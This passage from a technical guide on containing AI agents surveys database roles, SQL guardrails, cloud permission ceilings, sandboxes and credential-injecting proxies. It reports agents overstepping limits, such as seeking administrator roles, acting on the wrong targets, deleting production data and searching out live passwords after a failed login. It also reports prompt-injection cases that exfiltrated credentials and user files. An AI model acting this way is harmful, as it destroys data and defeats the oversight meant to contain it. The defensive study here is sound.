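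Row-level security could have made the first DELETE harmless. Suppose the administrator had created a role called `agent_cleaner` for this kind of work and limited it to the test account:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY test_orders_only ON orders
    TO agent_cleaner
    USING (customer_id = 9001);
```

The agent's faulty statement would then have matched only the 40 test orders, because the other 1,272 would have been hidden from this role. But someone must know in advance which rows are safe to delete. Once the administrator turns on row-level security, other roles also need their own policies, or all orders will be hidden from them.

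### Three published designs

JPMorganChase's AgentNLQ answers questions by writing SQL and running it. It can try each question up to four times, using the database's error messages and results to improve the next attempt. Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a guardrail that blocks insert, update, delete, merge, create, alter, drop, truncate and replace statements. This denylist (a list of forbidden commands) omits GRANT and REVOKE, both of which PostgreSQL refuses in a read-only transaction. A system that only answers questions could permit SELECT and refuse everything else, so that any command its designers forgot would be blocked. Bogdanov and colleagues report that AgentNLQ answered 78.1% of the questions in BIRD's development set correctly, but they did not measure how well the guardrail works.

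*SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes a system whose main limit is on the database connection. The program switches each connection to read-only as soon as it opens, and PostgreSQL then rejects any INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or DROP. This suits a system that sends failed queries back to the model for up to five rounds of repair, because the limit applies to every new version without another check. The system also returns at most 50 rows to the user by default and shows the model only three. It has no time limit yet, but Ijaz suggests adding one for applications that need fast answers.

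The design is stronger than AgentNLQ's denylist, but it depends on the read-only setting staying on. Ijaz describes no separate filter for statements that might change that setting. The sample code also connects as `postgres`, by convention the name of PostgreSQL's superuser. Anyone who copies it unchanged would have only the read-only setting to stop a superuser account from modifying the database. Using a role with only SELECT permission would add a second safeguard with little extra work.

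Soteria checks every tool call an agent makes, and SQL is only one part of its work. In He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, a model first writes a plan, and a theorem prover tests whether the plan can break any of the written rules. A monitor then checks each call again just before it runs. Six of the rules concern databases:

- The agent must list the available tables before it runs a query.
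- It must look up a table's structure before it inserts a row.
- It must do the same before it updates one.
- A query must not contain DROP TABLE, DROP DATABASE or TRUNCATE.
- A query that contains DELETE must also contain WHERE.
- The same applies to UPDATE.

The last three rules search for words in the SQL text instead of using a parse tree, so they would block a harmless query that searches a log for the word TRUNCATE. They also cannot determine whether a WHERE belongs to the DELETE or to another part of the query. They would allow the deletion of 1,312 orders.

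Soteria had no rule violations in 207 tasks with any of four models, while the other methods compared followed the rules in at most 93% of tasks. This is little evidence of how well Soteria handles SQL, because only 43 of the tasks used the rule set that includes the database rules, and these involved terminals, files and documents. The other 164 used ready-made tools for airline bookings and retail orders. The absence of violations also shows only that the agents followed the rules as written, and He and colleagues corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

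In the study's tests on 50 airline tasks, agents with a verified plan but no monitor still broke the rules 12 times with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 times with Gemini 3 Flash. With the monitor there were no violations, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. The agents did not always follow a correct plan, so their actions still had to be checked at the moment of execution.

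### A second model as the check

Some systems use a second model to check whether a query complies with the policy. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested this on two sets of database questions, Spider and BIRD. They gave each database four roles with different access to tables and columns. One model wrote the SQL, and a second used the query, the user's identity and the policy to decide whether to permit the query. For comparison, they also tested a simpler setup in which a single model did both jobs at once.

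They scored refusals by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of refusals that were correct, and recall is the share of forbidden requests that the system refused. The miss rate is therefore 1 minus recall. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini without examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark and setup | F1 | Miss rate | Refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, one model | 0.797 | 29.2% | 8.8% |
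| Spider, with verifier | 0.877 | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| BIRD, one model | 0.701 | 23.8% | 35.1% |
| BIRD, with verifier | 0.852 | 5.3% | 22.5% |

The verifier helped a great deal, but it still let through about one forbidden request in seven on Spider. On BIRD, the F1 score of the two-model setup fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones, which companies with many tables and roles are likely to have. Training a model on the task gave the best score on Spider, 0.933 for Mistral-7B, but the same model reached only 0.663 on BIRD, whose databases it had not trained on.

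These misses were avoidable. Klisura and colleagues determined the correct decision for each request with an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns the request needed with the role's permissions. PostgreSQL makes the same comparison whenever a role runs a query. For rules that a GRANT statement can express, a second model is therefore less reliable than the database and costs more to run. The model may still be useful for explaining a refusal, or for rules that nobody has managed to write down precisely.

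### Column rules while the model writes

PostgreSQL can grant or deny a role the use of a column, but an ordinary grant does not distinguish between ways of using it. For example, a company might want analysts to see average salaries but not individual ones. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) gives each column one of four labels. Public columns can appear anywhere in a query, hidden columns cannot appear at all, condition-only columns can appear only in conditions such as a WHERE clause, and aggregate-only columns can appear only inside COUNT, SUM or AVG.

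Their system, PCC-SQL, applies these labels while the model is writing. A language model scores every possible next token, or small piece of text, before choosing one. PCC-SQL tracks which part of the query the model has reached and, where a column name comes next, sets the score of every forbidden column to minus infinity so that the model cannot choose it. If salary is aggregate-only, the model can write `AVG(salary)` but cannot list individual salaries. If no permitted column is left, the system refuses the question.

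In tests with three open models and three benchmarks, PCC-SQL never produced a query that broke a column rule. The table compares methods on one benchmark of 1,034 questions, using Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. Leakage is the share of questions that led to a forbidden query, and coverage is the share that led to a permitted query that ran without error.

| Method | Leakage | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 30.66% | 50.10% |
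| Second pass by the same model as verifier | 12.96% | 28.05% |
| Up to three retries after a detected violation | 0.39% | 50.19% |
| PCC-SQL | 0% | 88.69% |

Retries also removed almost all the leakage, so PCC-SQL's larger benefit is that it answers more questions. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that the verifier did poorly because it was the same model as the writer and tended to miss the same violations.

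With the larger Qwen model, PCC-SQL returned the correct result for 48.2% of the permitted questions on this benchmark and 18.2% on a harder one based on BIRD, so coverage does not guarantee a correct answer. PCC-SQL has to change the model's scores directly, which the providers of many commercial models do not allow. It doesn't support WITH clauses, window functions (calculations across related rows) or queries that combine several result sets. The labels cannot prevent every disclosure, since the average salary of a department with one employee is that employee's salary.

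The database can also enforce rules about how a query may combine data. Summers and Wu (2026) argue in *Data Flow Control* that it should, because access control determines who may read data but not what they may derive from it. In their example, an agent copies receipts into a table of tax-deductible expenses. The agent may read the first table and write to the second, so it passes every permission check even if it deducts the full price of a dinner when the law allows only half. Their program, Passant, rewrites each query so that the database tests such rules while the query runs. In the example, the database does not insert the row for the dinner. Passant added almost no running time on five database systems, including PostgreSQL. It does not yet support negation or recursion, and it checks one query at a time, so an agent could still combine the permitted results of several queries into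 something the rules forbid.

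## By design: checking serverless functions and the permissions they run under

Unlike a SQL statement, which runs once and which the harness can often roll back, a serverless function stays in the cloud account after the agent's session ends. The provider may run it thousands of times before anyone reads the code.

*ALPS* (Shin, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes three ways to start a function: a web request, a direct call from another function, or an event such as a file upload. Each time, the provider issues temporary credentials according to the policies attached to the function's role. If the role is too broad, every run has the same excess permissions, including runs that process input from strangers.

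### What the review covers

A reviewer needs to look at more than the source code:

| Part | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Does it do what the user asked and nothing more? | It deletes files after reading them |
| Dependencies | Which outside packages does it load, and which versions? | The agent invented a package name, and a stranger has since registered it |
| Trigger | What starts the function, and who can cause that? | The function writes to the bucket that triggers it, so it keeps restarting itself |
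| Role | Which operations can it perform, and on what? | It can administer the whole account |
| Secrets | Where does it get its passwords and keys? | The agent wrote a password into the source code |
| Network access | Which addresses can it reach? | It could send customer data to any website |
| Time and spending | How long can it run, how many copies can run at once, and what can they cost? | A loop runs up a large bill overnight |

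Spending alerts usually arrive after the cost has occurred, so a cap on simultaneous runs is the safer limit.

The role needs careful checking because it often grants more permissions than the function needs. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) studied 789 AWS Lambda applications from open-source projects. Their program reads each function's code, lists its calls to cloud services, and compares the permissions those calls need with the ones the developer granted. It found excess permissions in 376 applications (47.7%). The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. On average, applications had 683 permissions and needed 2.4, mainly because developers used wildcards, which are asterisks that stand for many operations or resources.

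In 88.6% of the applications, all functions shared one policy. One task-management program had five functions that each needed only one permission on a database table, but all five had the same six permissions. The function that lists tasks could therefore also delete them.

The program misses calls made through some third-party packages, so it probably counts some necessary permissions as excess. The study also doesn't separate code written by agents from code written by people.

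### From planned change to deployment

A deployment check can work in six steps:

1. The agent submits code and configuration. A deployment tool works out what it would create, change or delete, without doing any of it yet.
2. The check compares this plan with the current state of the account. A new permission then stands out, even if the agent described the change as a small bug fix.
3. A rule program tests the plan against written rules. For example, every function must have a time limit, and no source file may contain a password.
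4. The check compares the requested permissions with a fixed ceiling, the most that a function of this kind may have.
5. The check refuses the plan, asks a person or lets it proceed.
6. If the plan proceeds, the deployment tool publishes a new version and keeps the old one, so that an operator can switch back.

The decision in step 5 can depend on where the change will take effect. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes such a scheme for agents that operate Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Ordinary changes proceed automatically in development, send a notification in staging and need approval in production. Deletions need approval in development and staging, and the system refuses them in production.

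Under this scheme, the approver sees who made the request, the reason for it, the exact arguments and the expected changes. The approval expires and covers only that call, so an agent cannot use it to make a different change.

Switching back to the old version in step 6 restores the code but may leave other changes in place. On AWS, a role's policy is separate from the function, so any permission added for the new version remains until someone removes it. Files the function deleted also stay deleted. Podala Narasimha recommends GitOps, in which the agent proposes changes to configuration files in a repository and other software applies them after review. If the role's policy is in the same repository, an operator can reverse the code and the permissions together.

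### Permission ceilings

A ceiling limits what a role can do. A function running under the role can use only the permissions that appear in both the role's own policy and the ceiling. Even an administrator role can do no more than read one storage bucket if that is all the ceiling permits.

AWS calls this kind of ceiling a permissions boundary and applies it whenever the function calls a service. The comparison in step 4 is still useful because the agent learns of the problem before deployment, but the boundary also limits roles the comparison missed.

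The ceiling works only if the agent cannot change or avoid it. An agent that can create roles without a boundary, or attach an existing administrator role to its own function, can gain permissions it wasn't meant to have. These powers are the cloud equivalent of SQL's GRANT, and an agent that deploys functions shouldn't have them. Podala Narasimha proposes that a platform team control the link between programs and cloud roles. The review must also cover policies attached to resources, since a bucket's own policy can grant access separately from the function's role.

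Comparing two policies as text is unreliable because wildcards, conditions and exceptions can make very different texts grant the same access. AWS's Zelkova translates policies into logical formulas and uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To compare a new policy with an old one, the solver looks for a request that only the new one allows. If none exists, the change adds no access. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can compare a draft policy with an existing one before deployment, although Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe AWS's tools as reporting excess permissions only afterward.

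### A function that needs one bucket

Suppose a company keeps sales reports in a storage bucket and asks an agent for a function that checks each new file for missing columns. The agent submits this plan, shown here in simplified form:

```json
{
  "function": "check-sales-report",
  "trigger": "new file in sales-reports",
  "permissions": [
    {"action": "*", "resource": "*"}
  ]
}
```

The two asterisks permit every operation on every resource, so this is an administrator role. The function would pass any test that checks whether it finds missing columns.

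The company's rule is in Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent:

```rego
package deploy.functions
import rego.v1

ceiling := {
    "s3:GetObject": {
        "arn:aws:s3:::sales-reports/*",
        "arn:aws:s3:::product-photos/*",
    },
}

default decision := "refuse"

decision := "continue" if {
    every p in input.permissions {
        p.resource in ceiling[p.action]
    }
}
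```

The ceiling permits only reading files in two buckets. The rule rejects a plan unless every requested permission appears in the ceiling. The agent's plan requests the action `*`, which the ceiling does not list, so the rule rejects it. Like any allowlist, the ceiling also blocks operations that its author did not think of.

The agent then submits a plan with a much narrower policy, which looks like this in AWS's own format:

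```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::sales-reports/*"
  }]
}
```

The function can now read the sales reports but cannot change or delete them, or read any other bucket. (A real function would normally also need permission to write its log.)

The rule would also have allowed the function to read the product photos, because they are within the ceiling. A check can find that excess only by comparing the policy with what the code does. Yeboah-Duako and Datta's program does this and can generate a trimmed policy. They tried the trimmed policies on 31 functions. On AWS itself, 15 functions worked under both the old and trimmed policies, 6 failed under both, and 1 worked only under the old policy. Deployment problems prevented a comparison for the other 9. In a local imitation of AWS, a different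 function failed under its trimmed policy because the program had overlooked a call made through a third-party package. A trimmed policy therefore needs testing before it replaces the old one.

A task can have more than one narrowest policy. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. For 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud services, several minimal grants would be enough, and each authorised different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Someone then has to decide which extra access is least harmful. Risk ratings may not settle the choice, since Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) and one that reaches 355.

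### An administrator role for reading bills

The agent at Anthropic that was asked for read-only billing access made a similar mistake when it tried to get full administrative control of the cloud account. The agent, Claude Code, was running in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action. This classifier, a model rather than a deployment rule, stopped the attempt. Claude then either found a safer way to proceed or consulted the user.

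A fixed ceiling would also have blocked this role, without interpreting the request. The classifier has an advantage in less extreme cases. If the ceiling allows changes to billing settings because another task needs them, it will let through a role that can make those changes even when the user asked only to read. A model that sees the request can detect the difference, but it can also make mistakes. Anthropic chose this case as one of three successes to publish, so it doesn't show how often the classifier misses an excessive role.

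### A complete rule in Kubernetes

Kubernetes can apply written rules to a change when it reaches the cluster, the group of machines Kubernetes manages. Podala Narasimha gives a full example written as a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, Kubernetes' built-in format for such rules. The example covers long-running programs rather than serverless functions, but the method is the same.

| Part of the rule | Content |
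|---|---|
| Operations covered | Creating, updating or deleting the objects that define which programs run and in how many copies |
| Accounts covered | Those in the namespace `agents` (a namespace is a named division of the cluster) |
| Condition 1 | The change does not affect the agents' own namespace or those that Kubernetes uses to run itself |
| Condition 2 | The change is not a deletion |
| Condition 3 | The number of copies stays above zero |
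| If a change breaks a condition | Refuse it and record the attempt |
| If Kubernetes cannot evaluate the rule | Refuse the change |

Kubernetes' ordinary permissions can allow or forbid changing how many copies of a program run, but they cannot block only a change to zero, which would shut the program down. The admission rule can block that change because it examines the content of the request. The cluster enforces the rule, so an agent cannot avoid it by bypassing the gateway that normally checks its tool calls.

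In Podala Narasimha's architecture, agents contact the cluster only through tool servers, which use accounts in a different namespace. The list of accounts in the rule as printed would not cover them. The design calls for rules that match both agents and tool servers, so an operator who copies the example has to add the tool servers' accounts. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the rules work in practice.

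### Harm within the permitted limits

A permission ceiling guarantees a limit on what a function can do. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes. As with a restricted database role, the guarantee holds only if the provider's software enforces the ceiling and the ceiling is set correctly.

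A function can stay within the bound and still behave incorrectly. For example, one that is allowed to update prices can write the wrong prices every night. Podala Narasimha lists "harmful but policy-compliant actions" among the remaining risks and relies on human review to catch them.

A function that can call other functions can also reach more than its own role shows. In an example from Shin and colleagues, function A has access to only the first of two databases, and function B has access to only the second. If A can call B, then A, and any user who can start A, may be able to get data from the second database. Each role looks correct on its own, so a reviewer has to treat permission to call another function as possible access to everything that function can reach.

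Permissions also tend to grow after deployment, for instance when someone widens a role for an urgent repair and never narrows it again. ALPS, a system by Shin and colleagues, derives a list of permitted calls from a function's source code and uses a language model to insert checks that block all other calls at run time, even if the role has since grown to allow them. ALPS extracted the necessary permissions with 94.8% coverage across 8,322 functions, and the checks added an average of 3.9 to 7.2 milliseconds to each run, depending on the provider. But because the list comes from the code, it would include a harmful call that an agent had written there, so the code still needs review.

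### How well agents judge targets and permissions

A ceiling on permissions still lets the agent choose the target and the exact permissions within that ceiling. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of target on 69 kinds of infrastructure task, such as rolling back a release or raising a temporary processor quota. They wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it states the action, how precisely it identifies the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or production system. The test environment and the one correct action stay the same across versions, and a program compares the environment before and after each run.

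The tests covered five combinations of agent product and model, with confirmation prompts switched off. The agents changed the wrong thing or exceeded the necessary scope in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination. Among runs in which the agent took action, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%.

The precision of the target made the largest difference. These figures cover only runs in which the agent acted, and one run can count in both of the last two rows:

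| Result | Target named exactly | Target described most vaguely |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Exceeded the necessary scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

The agents were hardly more cautious when more was at stake. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request was for an operation on a contained system and in 64.0% when the system was shared or in production. A deployment check should therefore require the exact name of each bucket, table or role, and ask the user for any name the request did not specify.

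The surrounding software affects whether an agent asks a clarifying question on its own. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked one in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, another coding agent. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier. They also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4. All three models are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

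In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models choose permissions. They gave models 120 realistic terminal tasks and asked them to write a policy for each, stating which files an agent could read, write or execute. People had reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs then tested whether the model's policy allowed an agent to finish the task and whether it allowed an attack to succeed.

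In this test, leading models often left out permissions that the task needed while granting others that were unused or sensitive. More reasoning only made each model's errors more consistent, with some models writing policies that were too broad and others writing policies too restrictive to work.

In Yan and colleagues' tests on file permissions, splitting the work into two steps helped. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then reviewed each entry and removed what it could not justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often against every model tested. A deployment check could work the same way, with one step proposing a role and another reviewing each permission, though cloud roles involve many more operations than file permissions.

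There are few studies of serverless functions written by agents. In *LLMs for Generation of Architectural Components*, Arun, Tedla and Vaidhyanathan (2025) had five models, including GPT-4, generate 145 functions for four open-source projects. They measured whether the functions passed the projects' tests and the quality of the code, but not which permissions the functions needed or received. It is therefore still unclear how often current agents give a function too broad a role.

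## By design: sandboxes that hold no production credentials

Database roles and permission ceilings limit what code can do to the services it calls, while a sandbox limits what the code can reach from the machine where it runs. Even good isolation is of little use if the sandbox contains the password to a live database.

### How each kind of sandbox separates code from its host

A program must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, contact another computer or start another program. These requests are called system calls. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies sandboxes by where their boundary lies. Some share the host's kernel, some rely on a language runtime, and others give the code a separate kernel.

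The lightest sandboxes run the code as an ordinary process and use the host's kernel to restrict what it can do. On Linux, Landlock restricts the files and network ports a process can use, and seccomp blocks whole types of system call. Bubblewrap exposes only chosen directories to the process. On macOS, Seatbelt enforces a written policy in the kernel. These limits also apply to every program the process starts, as in Codex's sandbox.

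*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that runs agents' commands under Landlock and seccomp restrictions. In ten checks, the tool blocked forbidden file access and network connections, enforced limits on memory and processes, and allowed permitted operations. It added about 5 ms to a command's start-up time, and Redis, a widely used database, ran at normal speed. The code still shares the host's kernel and can read every file the policy allows. Sandlock is not designed to protect against kernel flaws, and Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine for servers whose users may attack one another.

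A container, such as Docker's, has its own file system, built from a packaged image, and its own view of processes and the network. It still uses the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can expose every customer on the same server (*Aquifer*, 2026). In Wang and Zheng's tests, a trivial command took about a quarter of a second in Docker, about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. Redis in Docker reached about 76% of its normal throughput.

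Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, called Sentry, is an ordinary program that handles most system calls, while another component passes file requests to the host. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of a virtual machine because the host's kernel still handles some calls. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found that when other programs on the server used a lot of memory, containers and gVisor slowed down because they competed for the same locks in the host's kernel, while Firecracker virtual machines did not. According to *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, gVisor adds 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and slows sequential file reads by about 20% to 40%.

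Firecracker, which AWS uses for Lambda, runs each job in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel still has to break out of the program that runs the virtual machine before it reaches the host. The microVM and the host share the physical hardware and a narrow interface of virtual devices. Kata also runs each container in a microVM. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) compared container software and found that Kata had the lowest web-server throughput at almost every file size.

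WebAssembly is an instruction format that a program called a runtime executes. The code can access only the memory assigned to it, and it can reach files or the network only through functions that the host supplies. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) supplies a single function for calling services, so every outside effect passes through one point where the host can check it. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* uses Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, to run agent-written charting code in the user's browser instead of on the company's server.

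*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) promises "bulletproof isolation" from WebAssembly. That is an overstatement, because a flaw in the runtime, or an overly powerful function supplied to the code, would let the code escape the sandbox. WebAssembly also runs only software compiled for it, so an agent cannot simply use the shell tools already on the machine. NVIDIA calls WebAssembly lighter than containers or virtual machines but gives no timings.

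### What isolation costs in time

*Nanvix* (2026) compares several kinds of sandbox on one server. The test starts a small web program from nothing and measures the time until it answers its first request. The last column shows the time for a later request, when the program is already running.

| Sandbox | Median start | Slowest 1% of starts take at least | Later request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary process) | 3 ms | 19 ms | 0.12 ms |
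| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | 84 ms | not listed |

A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine that has already started, so the host can restore it without booting a kernel. gVisor starts faster than an ordinary Firecracker machine but handles each later request more slowly.

Startup times from different studies are hard to compare because they include different steps. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) reports that Firecracker boots in about 125 ms, with 3 MB of memory overhead per machine. The 1,055 ms figure also includes setting up a network device, starting the web program and answering a request. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing system, measured 2.4 seconds for Firecracker and 1.9 seconds for Kata.

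For agents that analyse data, loading software packages can take much longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three large Python packages on a machine that had no copy of the image. The sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the layer that held the packages took 15.0 of those seconds. Restoring a snapshot with one of the packages already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

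Nobody can prepare a snapshot with everything an agent will need, because the agent chooses each step after seeing the previous result. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore keep a set of small snapshots and, for each script, pick the one that should be ready soonest.

A one-second startup delay hardly matters if a sandbox lasts a whole session, since the model often takes that long to respond, but it matters more if every command gets a new sandbox. Podala Narasimha recommends one sandbox per session, taken from a pool of machines that are already running.

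### Why files and the network both need limits

Code that can read a private key and open any network connection can leak the key. Blocking the network alone is not enough, because code that can write anywhere could change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, where the network is open.

Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS to limit file and network access. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that, by default, a command can write only inside the directory where the agent is working but can read almost the whole computer. Its network traffic goes through a proxy that permits approved domains and asks the user about new ones. A command can therefore read a private key in the developer's home directory, and only the network limit keeps it from sending the key elsewhere.

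A team can tighten this in the project's settings file:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The last two entries hide the home directory except for the project. `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code stop if the sandbox cannot start, instead of showing a warning and running commands unprotected. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents the agent from asking to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. These settings cover only shell commands, while Claude Code's file-editing tools follow separate permission rules.

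NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats three limits as mandatory:

- no network connections except to known destinations
- no writing outside the working directory
- no writing to the agent's own configuration files, even inside that directory

The third limit is necessary because configuration files can list commands that the harness runs automatically, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA advises blocking the agent from editing these files even when the user approves the edit.

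### One request through an outbound proxy

An outbound proxy is a program outside the sandbox that makes network connections for the code inside. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes a system that runs each agent in a Firecracker virtual machine with no network card, so the proxy is the only way to reach the internet. Suppose the agent's code needs a package from `pypi.org`, the main public store of Python packages:

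1. A small program inside the virtual machine passes the request for `pypi.org` to the proxy on the host.
2. The proxy finds the name on its allowlist.
3. The proxy looks up the network address that belongs to the name. It refuses private addresses and the cloud provider's metadata address, where programs on a cloud machine can often collect that machine's credentials.
4. A policy program that the agent cannot reach allows or refuses the connection and signs a record of its decision.
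5. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked. It does not look up the name again, since a second lookup might return a different address.
6. The code's opening message for an encrypted connection names the server it wants. If this name is not `pypi.org`, the proxy forwards nothing.
7. The package travels back along the same path.

If a name is not on the allowlist, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The proxy does not look up the name before approval, because a lookup sends the name to outside servers and code can hide data in the name. Ghosh cites a case OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent reached an outside chatbot through such lookups because the network filter did not cover them.

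All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed, including one in which the proxy had to refuse the metadata address. The checks show that the parts work as described, but not that a determined attacker would fail.

An allowlist controls where the code can connect but not what it does there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. The proxy has to permit connections to Anthropic's servers because Cowork cannot work without them. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could supply an attacker's key for Anthropic's service and induce Claude to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

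Anthropic added a second proxy, which accepts requests to those servers only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. It also concluded that each allowlist entry should count as permission to use every function at that address. A broad entry such as `github.com` is therefore risky, because anyone can open an account there and receive data. Claude Code's standard proxy checks only the name of the destination and cannot read encrypted traffic, so a company that wants to inspect the content has to install a proxy that decrypts it.

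### Keys that never enter the sandbox

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested whether a user could unwittingly start an attack. The researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a request to send the contents of a cloud credentials file to an outside address, and the employee ran it. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 repeat runs. A check that compares actions with the user's request would probably have missed this, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking access to the file or the address would have stopped it.

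Keeping keys out of the sandbox is the more reliable protection. Keys usually get in through files, such as those where cloud tools store their logins, or through environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to every program it starts. A command can therefore inherit a production password it never needed. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task requires. When Tracekit Box copies a project into the virtual machine, it leaves out the types of file that normally contain credentials. It also refuses to start if it finds the value of a protected key in any remaining file. Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes sandbox omits the service account token, which programs in Kubernetes normally receive and can use to send instructions to the cluster.

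The agent may still need to use a service that requires a key. In that case, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the key to approved requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code on the web, which runs in Anthropic's cloud, does this for Git:

1. The Git program in the sandbox sends its request to the proxy with a credential made for that purpose, which has limited scope.
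2. The proxy checks the credential and the content of the request. For example, the agent may send changes only to the branch configured for the session.
3. The proxy adds the real access token and forwards the request to GitHub.

Tracekit Box applies the same idea to other services. The code receives a meaningless placeholder instead of the real key. When the code sends a request to a host the key is meant for, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request. The proxy also removes the real key from responses, in case a service includes it.

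A proxy of this kind prevents the agent from copying a key, but the agent can still use the key through the proxy. If PocketOS had kept its account-wide Railway token behind a proxy that added it to every request to Railway, the deletion would still have gone through. To prevent such harm, either the proxy has to check the requested operation, as Anthropic's does for Git, or the token's permissions have to be too narrow to allow it.

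Tokens should also expire soon. NVIDIA suggests a credential broker, a service that issues short-lived tokens on demand. In Claude Cowork, the user's own credentials stay in the host's protected store, and the virtual machine receives a less privileged token for a single session. Revoking that token leaves the user's login intact. A short lifetime mainly limits what a thief can do later with a stolen token, and does little against a quick mistake. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a five-minute token would have lasted long enough.

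Where the agent itself runs also affects which keys are exposed. Red Hat, which is building sandboxing into its own AI platform, distinguishes three arrangements:

- The whole agent runs inside the sandbox and holds no credentials.
- The agent's control program runs elsewhere and sends code to a disposable sandbox, with credentials kept apart from both the code and its files.
- Only the generated code runs in a sandbox, while the agent's own process keeps its credentials and full access.

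Red Hat considers the last arrangement a reasonable start but advises companies to move to one of the others for agents with access to production. The agent can still do damage through any tool that runs in the unprotected process, even if the generated code is well isolated.

### Separate accounts and masked data

If development and production use separate cloud accounts, with different databases and passwords, an agent that finds a development key and uses it carelessly cannot affect production, because the key isn't valid there. The PocketOS deletion showed that the separation has to include the credentials.

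Developers still need realistic data to test their programs. A team can generate fake records or mask real ones by replacing names, addresses and other identifying values while preserving the format and the links between tables. A scheduled job should do the masking under an account that agents cannot use, because an agent that masked the data itself would need access to production.

Masked data may still identify a person through an unusual combination of the remaining values, and some faults appear only with the original data. A developer investigating such a fault may need read-only access to production for a short time, which exposes private data but doesn't allow the developer to delete it. Fake data is also useful for trying out unfamiliar tools. Anthropic recommends it for remote services outside its reviewed directory, because operators can change how a service behaves after a user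 has approved it.

### One command in four settings

Suppose an agent is repairing the code that sets up an online shop's database. It decides to start again from an empty table and runs this command:

```bash
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DROP TABLE customers;"
```

`psql` is PostgreSQL's command-line program, and `DATABASE_URL` is an environment variable that holds a database's address and password. In this example, no pre-execution check intervenes, and each password belongs to an account with permission to drop the table.

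In the second and third settings below, the variable contains an outdated password for a test database. The login fails, so the agent searches the project, finds the live address and password in a settings file, and reruns the command with them.

| Setting | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| `DATABASE_URL` contains the live password, and the sandbox permits the connection | PostgreSQL drops the live table | All customer records since the last backup; the shop is down until someone restores the rest |
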